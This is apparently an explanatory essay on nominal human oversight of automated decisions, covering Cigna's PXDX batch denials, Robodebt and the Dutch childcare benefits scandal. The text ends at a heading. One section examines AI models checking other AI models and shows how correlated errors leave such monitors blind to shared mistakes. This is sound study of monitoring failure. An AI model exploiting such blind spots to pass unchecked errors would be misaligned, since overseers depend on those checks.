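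Paying for correct final decisions costs much more. At an error rate of 0.5 percent, a careful check raises the chance that the final decision is correct by only half a percentage point, so the reward must again be $400, but the agency now pays it for every correct decision, including the 99.5 percent that the program got right by itself. Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove that under simple schemes like this the expected payment must grow at least in proportion to 1/*p*, where *p* is the AI's error rate. Even under more complicated schemes, the cost of keeping people careful grows without limit as AI errors approach zero, as long as pay depends only on the accuracy of the final output.

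Most caseworkers earn a salary rather than a reward for each error they catch, and many take pride in their work. The same incentive can still affect them through targets. If a manager counts claims closed per day, a careful check takes effort and lowers the count. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* argues that professional norms alone can't sustain attention when AI rarely fails. It adds that a rational leader may respond by delaying AI, by relying on it entirely and accepting occasional failures, or by choosing a less reliable system that keeps people engaged. A leader who drops review for this reason may have judged the system's accuracy correctly.

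### Cigna's batch denials

In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum described a review process at Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers, that seems to have been almost entirely nominal. According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 requests for payment over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total.

The system, called PXDX, compares each test or treatment with a list of conditions for which Cigna accepts it, and picks out claims that don't match. It doesn't appear to involve machine learning. Former employees said that doctors then signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files. One former Cigna doctor said it took "all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time." The doctors could stop a denial, but they didn't have the information or time to know when they should. Every month they received a scorecard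 of how many PXDX cases they had handled.

The motive looks more like saving money than overconfidence. Alan Muney, who led the team that created PXDX, explained that reviewing small claims properly had cost Cigna more than paying them. PXDX made denials cheap, and in 2014 Cigna estimated that adding one nerve test to the list would lead it to deny more than 17,800 claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per claim. Belief in the system's accuracy may also have played a part, since Muney maintained that it identified claims Cigna had a right to deny.

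Cigna expected only 5 percent of patients to appeal, so appeals could reveal few of its errors. Nick van Terheyden, a physician, appealed when Cigna refused to pay for a $350 blood test. An outside reviewer found the test medically necessary seven months after he had it. One reversal doesn't establish an error rate, and many of the other denials may have been correct.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that PXDX let doctors reject claims without examining them. The company said the system was meant to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that the reviews didn't deny anyone care because they took place after treatment. Hilton reports in *Plaintiff drops out of lawsuit accusing Cigna of improperly rejecting claims* that Cigna called a lawsuit by California patients "baseless" and said only a small subset of services went through PXDX.

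In March 2025 a federal judge let that lawsuit's claims for breach of fiduciary duty and unfair competition proceed, given Cigna's own requirement that a doctor evaluate the need for care, according to Courthouse News. Bloomberg Government's *AI, Algorithm-Based Health Insurer Denials Pose New Legal Threat* adds that three of the six plaintiffs lacked standing on some counts. By 24 August 2026 two named plaintiffs remained, and trial was set for 30 November 2027, according to *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). The court had not yet ruled on whether Cigna broke the law. A second proposed class action over PXDX is under way in Connecticut.

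### When AI checks AI

A second AI doesn't get bored or tired, and it can read every file. *Business leaders are using AI to cross-check AI outputs* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that some UK business leaders already use one AI to fact-check another. The article covers a survey by the research company GWI, in which 56 percent of leaders said they had made a major decision based on AI output that later turned out to be wrong or misleading. That figure doesn't show whether a second AI had approved the output.

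As the benefits example showed, a second AI helps much less if it shares the first one's blind spots. If the first AI is wrong in 2 percent of cases and the second misses 10 percent of those errors, 0.2 percent of all cases end in a wrong decision. That share rises to 1.2 percent if the second AI misses 60 percent of the errors.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for this overlap. If two systems have error rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and the correlation between their errors is *ρ*, then the share of cases that both get wrong is:

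*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ* × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Suppose each system is wrong on 2 percent of claims. If their errors are uncorrelated, both are wrong on 0.04 percent of claims, so the second misses only 2 percent of the first's errors. With a correlation of 0.26, both are wrong on about 0.55 percent, and the second misses about 27 percent of the first's errors. For the second to miss 60 percent, the correlation would have to be about 0.59. So when errors are rare, even a moderate correlation removes much of the protection a second system seems to offer.

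Gorbett and colleagues had 15 openly available models judge whether the same claims were true. Depending on the pair of models and the subject, up to 37 percent of the claims that both models accepted were false. Pairing models from different families helped surprisingly little. By one method of reading the models' internal activity, it lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted only fell from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. By another method, that share rose slightly. These models made so many errors that their errors often overlapped by chance. The same drop in correlation would help more with two systems that were each wrong 2 percent of the time, because the share of cases both got wrong would fall from about 0.75 to 0.55 percent.

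*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) also found substantial overlap in errors when it compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time. Picking among the wrong answers at random would have produced a match 33 percent of the time. The more accurate models made more similar errors, so better models won't necessarily be better at catching each other's mistakes.

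Adding more models doesn't help much either. On questions about Colombian law, a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3 percent of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5 percent of the time, according to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026). At least one model had the right answer to 98.4 percent of the questions, but the others usually outvoted it when it was alone. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates how many independent opinions a panel of *k* models is worth when the average correlation between their errors is *r*:

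effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

Nine AI judges with an average correlation of 0.391 are equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on the same 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors were independent, fewer than one such item would be expected.

A second model can still be worth having. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts that an AI had written. Two fresh reviews by the same model found 42.7 percent of the errors. One review by that model and one by a different developer's model found 56.7 percent, but still missed more than four in ten. The combination wasn't significantly better than two reviews by the other developer's model, so the gain may have come from using a stronger reviewer rather than a different one.

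### Who takes the blame

Human review that exists only in name can do harm beyond the errors it misses. Madeleine Clare Elish argued in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that when a complex automated system fails, the blame often falls on the nearest human operator, who may have had little control over it. A car's crumple zone protects the driver, but here a person absorbs the damage and protects the technology and the company behind it. Gaube and colleagues similarly warn of an illusion of human control, in which overseers are responsible for preventing harm but unable to do so.

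The Cigna case partly fits this. The denial letter van Terheyden received carried the signature of a doctor who had denied about 60,000 claims in a month, and journalists named several such doctors. But a reviewer's signature doesn't always shield the people above, since the patients sued Cigna, not the doctors, and the journalists also wrote about the executives who designed the system.

Ben Green makes a broader criticism in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), based on 41 policies. Green concludes that people are mostly unable to do the checking these policies require. The policies therefore create a false sense of security and help legitimize flawed algorithms, because an agency can answer any criticism by saying that a person makes the final decision. Green would instead require an agency to justify using the algorithm at all and to show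 evidence that its proposed human oversight works. The public would then review the plan.

Whether Green is right about a particular system depends partly on what the agency would have done without the promise of human review. If a minister approved a program only because of that promise, the nominal review contributed to every error the program made. If the agency would have bought the program anyway, a weak check is probably better than none, as long as it costs little and nobody relies on it.

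A requirement that an organization ignores can also become useful later. Cigna's rule that a doctor must evaluate the need for care apparently did little for patients when their claims arrived, but it gave them grounds to sue, which they did more than a decade after Cigna adopted the system. Under Green's proposal, Cigna would have faced the question at the start, but the proposal concerns governments, and a private insurer would face the question only if a regulator imposed something similar.

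### Designs that improve checking

One well-tested way to reduce automation bias is to make people think before they accept the AI's answer. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three versions of this with 199 participants, who had to decide before seeing the AI's recommendation, wait for it, or ask for it. These designs reduced overreliance more than explaining the recommendation did. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that worked best, so an organization that chooses review software by asking reviewers what they like may end up with a design that does less to prevent overreliance.

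The chest X-ray study suggested that reviewers are most useful when they know something the AI doesn't. According to Wharton Human AI Research, Moehring, one of the researchers, adds that a slightly weaker AI can sometimes improve a team's results if it was trained on information the person doesn't have.

To solve the incentive problem, Yin and colleagues propose that employers plant errors with known corrections and pay reviewers a bonus for each one they correct. If the agency plants errors in 5 percent of files and pays $40 for each one corrected, a careful check earns $2 on average from the planted errors alone, however rarely the program itself makes mistakes. The evidence so far comes from a mathematical model and simulations, not a trial with real workers. Reviewers must also be unable to recognize the planted errors, so the researchers suggest reusing real mistakes that people corrected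 in the past.

Planting errors is useful even without a bonus, because it measures the catch rate, which the agency's ordinary records don't show. If caseworkers catch 30 of 50 planted errors, their catch rate is 60 percent, give or take 14 percentage points. Mitchell and colleagues suggest giving reviewers a break, different work or more training when they miss too many. They also warn that planting errors is a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers could use the results to judge people's performance instead of improving the review.

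A similar test for AI reviewers doesn't require anyone to know the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues ask each model about a claim and its opposite, such as "sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". If two models accept both statements, they must share an error. After the researchers corrected for the models' tendency to answer yes, the test revealed between 30 and 78 percent of the shared errors in the models' answers. It can't reveal the rest, because when a model accepts the false statement and rejects the true one, its answers don't contradict each other.

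Mitchell and colleagues also recommend regular work without AI to preserve skills, and rewards for careful review instead of volume targets. Both seem sensible, though neither has as much experimental support as making people decide first. Nearly all of these designs take reviewers time. A caseworker has to read the file to form an opinion before seeing the program's answer. One with 89 claims to close by the end of the day will have trouble doing that, however well the screen is designed.

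## Robodebt: automated debts without a human check

Australia's Robodebt scheme took caseworkers out of most decisions. Between July 2015 and November 2019, the government used tax records and a fixed averaging rule to decide which welfare recipients it had overpaid, and demanded the money back. The government later admitted that it had no proper legal basis for debts based on averaging alone. According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the government asserted at least A$1.763 billion in such debts against about 433,000 people, and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them.

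The Department of Human Services (DHS), which paid benefits through Centrelink, ran the scheme. The Department of Social Services (DSS) was responsible for welfare policy and the law behind it. In July 2023 a Royal Commission, a public inquiry with the power to compel evidence, published a report on what had gone wrong. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) reproduces the report's overview.

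### What the automated process removed

DHS had compared benefit records with tax records for years, but before 2015 a mismatch was only a reason to look at a file. Officers reviewed about 20,000 files a year, choosing those with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment. An officer read the file and contacted the recipient to see whether there was a simple explanation. If there wasn't, the officer required the employer to supply detailed pay information before DHS decided whether to raise a debt.

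Under Robodebt, a program compared the income employers had reported to the tax office with the income each recipient had declared to DHS. If they differed, DHS sent the recipient a letter telling them to go online and explain. If the recipient didn't reply, couldn't explain the difference or agreed with the employer's total, the program spread that total evenly over the period the employer had given, which was often a whole financial year. If the average for a fortnight was too high for the benefit paid, the program recorded an overpayment. DHS could add a 10 percent penalty and take the money from current benefits or tax refunds, or use debt collectors.

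Under the new process, officers no longer checked the file, called the recipient or contacted the employer. This shifted the work to recipients. Some had to document earnings from five years before, although DHS's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. Some employers had gone out of business or wouldn't help. DHS staff also left the compliance division's phone number off the letters to make people respond online, because the expected savings depended on keeping staff out of the process.

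The main safeguard against a wrong debt was therefore the recipient's reply, and DHS had evidence that many people wouldn't reply. In its 2015 pilots, only about 40 percent made contact. Letters went to old addresses and to online accounts that former recipients no longer checked. Other people confirmed the annual figure online because it was correct, but DHS hadn't warned them that it would average that figure. By 27 January 2017, 99,404 people, or 76 percent of those in the online system, had debts based on averaging.

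The scheme also covered far more files. DHS planned to follow up 866,857 mismatches from three financial years, or about 289,000 a year. Officers had already reviewed the 20,000 or so most suspicious files from each year, and the Royal Commission thought these had probably yielded most of the recoverable money. Real debts were probably rarer among the remaining files, so a larger share of the flags would be false positives.

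### The averaging error

Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, A$26,000 in total, then loses the job and earns nothing for the other 13 fortnights of the year. Australian law bases benefits on actual income in each fortnight, so this person can properly claim benefits while unemployed. But the program divides A$26,000 by 26 and gets A$1,000 for every fortnight, including the 13 in which the person correctly declared no income.

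The size of the false debt depends on the benefit. Take an invented one that pays A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar of income above A$100. With no income, the person is entitled to the full A$500. With A$1,000, the entitlement would be 500 − 0.5 × 900 = A$50. The program therefore calculates a debt of:

13 × (A$500 − A$50) = A$5,850

With the 10 percent penalty, DHS would demand A$6,435 from someone who owes nothing.

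Suppose a second person has the same earnings but claims the benefit only during the 13 working fortnights, falsely declaring no income. Someone earning A$2,000 a fortnight is entitled to nothing, so this person owes the full A$6,500. The program again averages the earnings to A$1,000 a fortnight and calculates a debt of A$5,850. The honest and dishonest claimants get the same bill because averaging discards the timing of their earnings, which is the only fact that distinguishes them.

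Averaging gives the right answer if a person earned the same amount in every fortnight of the period the employer reported. Many people on benefits have casual or intermittent work, and the Federal Court of Australia held that this should have been obvious to the senior officials and ministers responsible. DHS had used averaging before 2015, but only in limited circumstances and often after the recipient agreed that the average matched their actual earnings.

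### Warnings before the launch

DHS outlined the scheme in an internal minute in June 2014, according to the legal magazine LSJ. The minute did not mention the law as an obstacle. DHS described the idea to DSS that October, and DSS asked its own lawyers, who advised in November that averaging was not consistent with the legislation. Policy advice given at about the same time added that a debt calculated this way might also be inaccurate.

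LSJ notes that there is no evidence that DSS sent the legal advice to DHS at the time, but DHS did learn its substance. DHS briefed Marise Payne, the human services minister, in January 2015. In a formal minute in February, it told Payne and Scott Morrison, the social services minister, that DSS had advised that the scheme would need a change in the law. On 20 February, Morrison agreed that the departments should develop the proposal and work on the necessary legal change.

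By 3 March the proposal for Cabinet no longer mentioned averaging. It said that no legislation was needed and that DHS would not change how it assessed income. A Cabinet committee approved it on 25 March. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford Investigation Report* (2026) explains part of this reversal. Mark Withnell, a senior DHS manager, knew that averaging would be central to the scheme but told two DSS officials that the scheme would not involve it.

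The Royal Commission also blamed Morrison, who knew that DSS had wanted a change in the law and did not ask why the advice had apparently been reversed within weeks. *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026) quotes the Commission's conclusion that Morrison "allowed Cabinet to be misled". He rejects this, and the anti-corruption commission later found that he had not engaged in corrupt conduct.

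The departments had a strong financial reason to avoid the legal question. The February minute estimated savings of A$1.2 billion, and the Cabinet proposal estimated A$1.1 billion from the same 866,857 reviews. The measure made up most of a A$1.7 billion package of budget savings. A lawful version would have required parliament to change the rules retrospectively for benefits people had already received, which the Royal Commission thought would certainly have met opposition. Officials also knew that Morrison wanted savings and had promised to be a "strong welfare cop on the beat". The Royal Commission described "a pervasive sense of pressure" that spread down through management.

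### What the checks saw

The in-house lawyers at DSS found the central flaw before the scheme began, but they could only advise. Their warning had no effect once the Cabinet proposal left out averaging. In early 2017, after the scheme had drawn heavy criticism, a DSS lawyer wrote new advice that DHS could use averaging "as a last resort" when a recipient had not supplied information. The lawyer cited no legislation or case law for this. The Royal Commission found that pressure on the lawyer had influenced the advice.

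DSS got another warning in August 2018, when the law firm Clayton Utz sent it draft advice that averaging was not permissible. DSS never had the advice finalized and did not act on it. As long as it stayed a draft, officials could avoid treating it as the department's legal position.

Staff inside DHS raised doubts too. *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* (Macdonald, 2023) says that in 2014 Tenille Collins, an assistant director in the compliance branch, had reservations about putting the proposal forward without testing it. Other public servants told the Royal Commission that they felt silenced when they spoke up, and some left the public service. Compliance officers had once been able to stop a wrong debt by phoning an employer, but under the new process managers told them to direct recipients back to the website. The online system worked so badly that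 DHS later had to hire many temporary workers to handle enquiries, but averaging continued.

The scale of the problem became public soon after September 2016, when DHS went from a trial with about 1,000 people to sending 20,000 letters a week, as many as the files officers had once reviewed in a year. In December, the main association of community welfare organizations wrote to the human services minister explaining the effects of averaging. By January 2017, the media had reported many demonstrably wrong debts, as well as a young man's suicide. DHS paused the online system that month to fix some of its problems.

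The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, then opened an investigation that could have ended the scheme. When the office asked DSS for its legal advice, DSS at first sent only the favorable advice from 2017. After the Ombudsman pressed for earlier advice, DSS sent the 2014 document and said DHS had since changed the process so that recipients could correct the income figures. This was untrue, because the proposal had always given recipients that opportunity. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary of DSS, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman by leaving out the 2014 advice and by giving false explanations of it.

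This deception does not fully explain the Ombudsman's failure. By March 2017 the office had both advices. One explained why averaging conflicted with the law, and the other cited no authority for the opposite view. The Royal Commission thought DSS's explanation of the difference made no sense even on its own terms. The Ombudsman still decided not to question the legality of averaging in the April 2017 report. DHS employees contributed a good deal to that report, which concluded that the system's rules accurately reflected the law.

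DHS then resumed the online system. For the next two years, ministers and officials answered critics by citing the Ombudsman's report, so the investigation had made the scheme harder to stop. When the Ombudsman raised the scheme's legality again in 2018, DHS persuaded the office to leave the subject out of its next report.

Several members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviews government decisions, overturned debts because averaged income could not by itself prove that someone owed money. DHS complied with each ruling by looking for other evidence in that case, but it kept averaging everyone else's income. It did not appeal to a higher level of the tribunal. It also did not refer the decisions to DSS, although an agreement between the departments required it to.

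The tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions, so other recipients and their lawyers could not easily learn that the argument had worked. Few people got that far, because recipients had to understand how DHS had calculated a debt to challenge it, and its notices did not explain the calculation. In mid-2018 a tribunal member relied on a critical article by Professor Carney, a former member, and DHS did refer that decision to DSS. The referral eventually led DSS to ask Clayton Utz for advice.

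Two recipients forced the government to change course by suing in the Federal Court in 2019. In the first case, *Masterton*, government lawyers told DHS in March that averaging had no legal basis in the applicant's circumstances. DHS chose to recalculate the debt from other evidence and reduce it to nothing, hoping to end the case, rather than defend averaging and risk a public ruling. It had used much the same tactic with the tribunal.

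This time, the government lawyers also suggested asking the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior legal advisers. In September 2019 the Solicitor-General advised that averaged tax data could not establish a debt without further evidence that the person had earned a steady income. On 19 November the minister announced that DHS would no longer raise debts on averaging alone. The settlement of the second case, *Amato*, became final shortly afterwards, and the court declared that averaged income was not enough to prove a debt.

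The court case succeeded without a contested judgment, apparently because the threat of one led the government to get an opinion from the Solicitor-General that the departments could not ignore. That opinion was essentially the same as the advice DSS's own lawyers had given almost five years earlier.

### The cost of repayment and settlement

A group of recipients started a class action on the day of the minister's announcement. In May 2020 the Solicitor-General advised that the government was bound to lose on one of its main claims, and the government promised to refund what it had collected and cancel the remaining debts. It settled the case in November 2020, on the day set for the trial, agreeing to pay A$112 million, including legal costs. The Federal Court approved the settlement in June 2021.

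The Royal Commission then made public thousands of documents that the recipients' lawyers had not seen. Two members of the class action used these documents to challenge that settlement, arguing that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had been recklessly indifferent to whether it was. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation. Rowland said in *Robodebt Class Action Appeal Settlement* that this would be the largest class action settlement in Australian history if the court approved it. Beach approved it on 23 June 2026. Including legal and administrative costs, the new settlement could total up to A$548.5 million.

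About 125,000 people have registered. After A$35 million goes to the company that funded the litigation, the remaining money averages about A$3,500 per registrant. Most people who repaid money they didn't owe can take A$1,750 without further proof. Others can get A$1,000 if they show that the debt caused them a loss. Anyone eligible can instead ask for an individual assessment, which may result in a much larger payment. People who developed a psychiatric illness after the death of someone close to them can also get compensation if a Robodebt materially contributed to that death.

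People who answered a Robodebt letter with payslips get nothing from the settlement if DHS used those payslips to calculate their debts. They went through the same stressful process, but they are legally excluded because their debts were not based on averaging. According to *New robodebt class action settlement*, a page updated in October 2026 by Services Australia, the agency that replaced DHS, the fixed payments should arrive between October 2026 and March 2027. Payments for individual assessments should start in mid-2028, more than a decade after many of the letters were sent.

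The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. That is almost exactly the sum of the A$1.763 billion in cancelled debts and the two settlements, so it probably includes about A$1 billion that the government had demanded but never collected. The money actually paid out comes to about A$1.4 billion:

A$751 million + A$112 million + A$548.5 million = A$1,411.5 million

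More than half of this is refunds of the recipients' own money. The two settlements alone cost up to A$660.5 million, excluding the cost of the staff who ran the scheme and later unwound it. The 2015 proposal put the expected gross saving at A$1.1 billion.

### What happened to the officials and institutions

The Royal Commission named six people in a sealed chapter and referred them to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC), which has now completed its investigation. The NACC's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* states that two of the six, Withnell and Wilson, engaged in serious corrupt conduct and the other four did not. Those four were Morrison, the former DHS secretary Kathryn Campbell, the DHS chief counsel Annette Musolino and the DSS official Catherine Halbert. The NACC did not refer anyone to prosecutors.

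In April 2024 the commission decided to take no action on any of the six referrals. After complaints, the inspector who oversees the commission found that the commissioner had engaged in "officer misconduct" by mishandling a conflict of interest involving one of the six people referred. A former High Court judge, Geoffrey Nettle, reconsidered the decision, and the investigation began in April 2025 under a deputy commissioner. The commission questioned all six people and 33 other witnesses in private hearings, and published its report in March 2026.

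The commission did not refer Withnell and Wilson for prosecution, although it was satisfied on the balance of probabilities that both had acted corruptly. A criminal court would need proof beyond reasonable doubt, and important parts of the case came from answers the commission had compelled them to give, which prosecutors cannot legally use against them. Felicity de Somerville, who had A$11,500 taken from her bank account in 2017, called the outcome "grossly disappointing" in Michael West Media's *‘Grossly disappointing’: robodebt victim’s despair* (2026).

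Morrison, the former minister, welcomed the report. In *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct* (Morrison, 2026), he argues that it also supports his evidence that income averaging was a longstanding practice. The Australian Public Service Commission's *Part A* describes separate inquiries into whether public servants had broken their code of conduct.

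The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations, several of them aimed at the checks that had failed. It recommended that departments attach relevant legal advice to new Cabinet proposals, and that they finalize draft legal advice within three months or record why they haven't. It also recommended that the tribunal's successor publish first-level welfare decisions, that department heads have a legal duty to help the Ombudsman, and that the government consider a body to audit automated decisions. The government accepted 56 of the recommendations, at least in principle, according to Services Australia. The National Anti-Corruption Commission made no recommendations because the government had already implemented the Royal Commission's recommendations on the budget process and responses to the Ombudsman.

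The commissioner, Catherine Holmes, was cautious about how much such rules could achieve. According to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023), she wrote in the report's preface that preventing another Robodebt would depend on the government of the day, because culture comes from the top.

### Overconfidence or indifference

Some evidence suggests that people believed in the scheme. Officials overestimated the number and size of the debts they would find, partly because they treated a mismatch as a debt. DHS was also familiar with averaging, which could have made the method look safer than it was. The National Anti-Corruption Commission thought colleagues might have persuaded Withnell by late February 2015 that the scheme did not need new legislation. After April 2017, a minister who had read only the Ombudsman's report had some reason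 to think the debts were sound.

The judge who approved the first settlement in 2021 also leaned toward error over bad faith, reasoning that a "stuff-up" is usually a better explanation than a conspiracy. The judge held that ministers and senior officials should have known that averaging was unreliable, but that there was little evidence they knew the scheme was unlawful.

The judge wrote this before the Royal Commission had uncovered most of the documents. Beach, who had the Commission's report when he wrote in 2026, thought there was a case for deliberate or reckless wrongdoing and that it became stronger from 2017 onward. No court has tested that case at trial, because the government settled. But the Royal Commission found "dishonesty and collusion" to hide the scheme's lack of legal foundation, and remarkably little interest in whether it was legal.

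Anyone who had read the 2014 legal advice had a reason to doubt the debts' accuracy as well as their legality. The two problems were nearly the same, because the law required debts to be based on actual fortnightly income and averaging often got that income wrong. Hiding the advice doesn't by itself prove that officials doubted the debts, though. An official could have believed that most of them were about right and hidden the advice because it threatened the savings.

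DHS rolled out the online system without properly evaluating its pilots, and did not test the screens with users until after the launch. It could have measured the error rate by checking 400 of the 99,404 averaged debts against payslips from employers, for a tiny fraction of the money at stake. When tribunal members showed that particular debts had no proper basis, it corrected those debts but kept using the method. These choices are much more consistent with a department that needed the savings and did not want to know how many debts were wrong than with one that had misjudged the program's accuracy.

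Overconfidence therefore plausibly explains how some of the people involved acted in 2015, but it doesn't explain the departments' conduct after January 2017 well. Morrison's position in 2015 is harder to classify. He told the Royal Commission that a minister should respect the public service's professionalism, set the direction and expect officials to deliver. If that is why he didn't ask about the missing legal warning, his misplaced confidence was in the officials, and a better estimate of the program's accuracy would not have corrected it.

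## The Dutch childcare benefits scandal: a risk model inside a punitive system

The Dutch tax authority kept caseworkers involved in decisions, whereas Robodebt removed them from most. From 2013 to 2019, a self-learning model selected childcare allowance applications it rated as likely to contain errors, and an employee then reviewed them by hand. Many parents still ended up with debts they couldn't pay, often because of a missing signature or a small unpaid bill. Human review failed to protect them largely because the reviewers applied a rule that required full repayment for small mistakes.

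### One small error, a full year's repayment

The allowance, which began in 2005, pays part of a family's childcare bill. Parents pay the rest, known as the personal contribution. The tax authority's benefits department pays the allowance in advance. Families with the lowest incomes get the most, so they also have the most to repay if the department reclaims it.

The law had no clause for hard cases. The Council of State, which advises on bills and includes the highest court for benefit disputes, recommended one in 2004, but the cabinet declined. According to the parliamentary inquiry report *Unprecedented injustice* (House of Representatives, 2020), the cabinet argued in effect that the department had to run like a machine and could not stop for exceptions.

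In 2009 the department asked the State Advocate, the government's lawyer, whether it could set the allowance at zero when parents had not paid their contribution. The State Advocate preferred a reduced allowance and an individual assessment, but considered it arguable that a strict reading of the law allowed zero. The department chose the strict reading because it believed it was dealing with fraud. It asked the courts to confirm this choice, and the Council of State let it stand. The department then treated administrative errors the same way.

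Suppose a family received €10,000 in childcare allowance for the year but paid only €900 of its €1,000 contribution. The department could have reclaimed a tenth of the allowance, €1,000, because a tenth of the contribution was missing. Marseille, a law professor, told the inquiry that the courts would have accepted this. Under the all-or-nothing rule, the department instead reclaimed all €10,000, a hundred times the unpaid amount, although the family had already spent the money on childcare.

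Parents with a large debt could normally ask for a payment plan based on what they could afford. If the tax authority thought they had probably acted with malice or gross negligence, it refused, and they had to repay everything in 24 equal monthly installments, about €417 each for a €10,000 debt. If they fell behind, it could seize their car or force the sale of their home.

The tax authority applied this label to between 25,000 and 35,000 people from 2012 to 2019. A random check later found that 94 percent of the labels were unjustified by the standards of 2020. Some labels failed the check because officials had not properly recorded a reason or told the parents what it was, so fewer than 94 percent of the labeled parents may have been honest. But the department could rarely show that a label was right. In February 2016, an internal memo proposed automatically labeling anyone who owed more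 than €3,000, to clear a backlog of 7,000 requests for payment plans. The inquiry could not establish what became of the proposal.

### How the model picked files

The department began using its risk classification model in April 2013. That spring, Dutch media exposed a Bulgarian gang that had claimed housing and healthcare benefits with fake addresses, and politicians demanded tougher checks.

*Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (Ministerie van Financiën, 2021), a letter sent to parliament on 26 November 2021, explains how the model worked. Every month, before payments went out, the model scored each application for childcare or rent allowance from 0 to 1. The average score was 0.05, and more than 90 percent of applications scored below 0.2. The department sent caseworkers the highest-scoring new applications and changes, as many as they had time to review. A parent's chance of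 selection therefore depended partly on other people's scores and on how many caseworkers were available that month.

The model learned from thousands of applications that caseworkers had already judged correct or incorrect. It gave more weight to features that were more common among the incorrect ones, such as a long distance between home and childcare. One feature was "Dutch citizenship: yes/no", and a "no" raised the risk score. Someone with both a Dutch and a Moroccan passport counted as a "yes", so this indicator did not penalize dual nationality. The indicator lost influence as the model received more examples of correct applications from people without Dutch nationality, and the department removed it from the childcare model in October 2018.

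The letter traces the indicator to the Bulgarian fraud and to employees' experience that applicants without Dutch nationality made more mistakes. But in *Beantwoording van Kamervragen Azarkan (DENK) over het Risicoclassificatiemodel van Toeslagen*, State Secretary de Vries (2022) told parliament that the reason could no longer be established because nobody had recorded why the department chose its indicators.

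From 2014 to 2019, caseworkers reviewed about 79,000 people whom the model had selected across the two allowances, according to the Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2022). Single people, people with low incomes and people without Dutch nationality were overrepresented among them. The letter also disclosed that a second indicator, the age of a person's citizen number, was linked to nationality. The department had included it to estimate how long someone had been in the Netherlands.

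Overrepresentation doesn't prove that the model was wrong about these groups, since low-income families receive larger allowances and people who struggle with Dutch forms may make more errors. But the department was in a poor position to know whether the model was wrong. It evaluated the model's technical performance and what the checks brought in, but by the ministry's own account it did not properly examine the results as a whole until late 2019.

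Caseworkers received each selected file with only a citizen number attached, and did not know the score or the reason for selection. This kept the score from swaying them, but they also could not investigate the specific suspicion. If the model had raised a score because the childminder was 40 kilometers from the family's home, a caseworker who knew this could have asked whether the mother worked near the childminder.

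Caseworkers checked the application against the legal conditions and asked for documents. If a parent didn't send one, or the department failed to record it properly, the caseworker could wrongly reduce the allowance. New applicants sometimes waited months for their first payment during these checks. A caseworker could clear a parent whose documents were in order, but the strict rule left little room to forgive a small mistake.

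### What the watchlist did to a parent

The tax authority also kept a database of possible fraudsters, known as FSV. It held about 250,000 people, and an anonymous report from an angry neighbor could be enough to get someone listed, according to NL Times' *Dutch tax authorities seriously violated GDPR privacy law with blacklist*. The Ministerie van Financiën wrote in its *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* of 8 December 2021 that the benefits department had put about half the people it registered in FSV on a separate watchlist. The ministry could not explain why it had chosen some and not others.

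A caseworker then reviewed every application or change that a listed parent submitted. Parents spent an average of 4.8 years on the watchlist, according to Enbergs, Nouws and Dobbe, in *Unsafe Social Welfare Systems*. Suppose each review has a 5 percent chance of turning up a small error, and a parent reports four changes a year, such as new working hours or a new income. That makes about 19 reviews in 4.8 years, and the chance that at least one of them finds an error is:

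1 − 0.95¹⁹ ≈ 62 percent

The chance is 5 percent for an equally careful parent whose file the department reviewed once. The listed parent seems far more suspicious only because caseworkers reviewed that parent's file more often.

The department then used the results of these reviews to train the model. If a listed parent's file was missing a signature, the application became an example of an incorrect one, even though no one would have noticed the same omission in an unlisted parent's file. Other parents with similar incomes and households could then get higher scores, which sent more of them to caseworkers and produced more training examples. Enbergs and colleagues call this a runaway feedback loop.

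They also describe how suspicion came to be treated as proof as cases moved between offices. A box marked "1x1" meant that a case needed further assessment. Caseworkers at the debt collection center had been misinformed that it meant proven fraud, so they believed that the people in these cases had no right to a personal payment plan.

The loop was probably weaker than "runaway" suggests. The department also trained the model on some randomly chosen applications, so the training data would have reflected how often ordinary files contained errors. The citizenship indicator also lost weight over time, so new evidence could correct at least some early suspicions. It is hard to say how much the watchlist raised other parents' scores. The extra reviews harmed the listed parents regardless of any effect on the model.

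### Whole groups under suspicion

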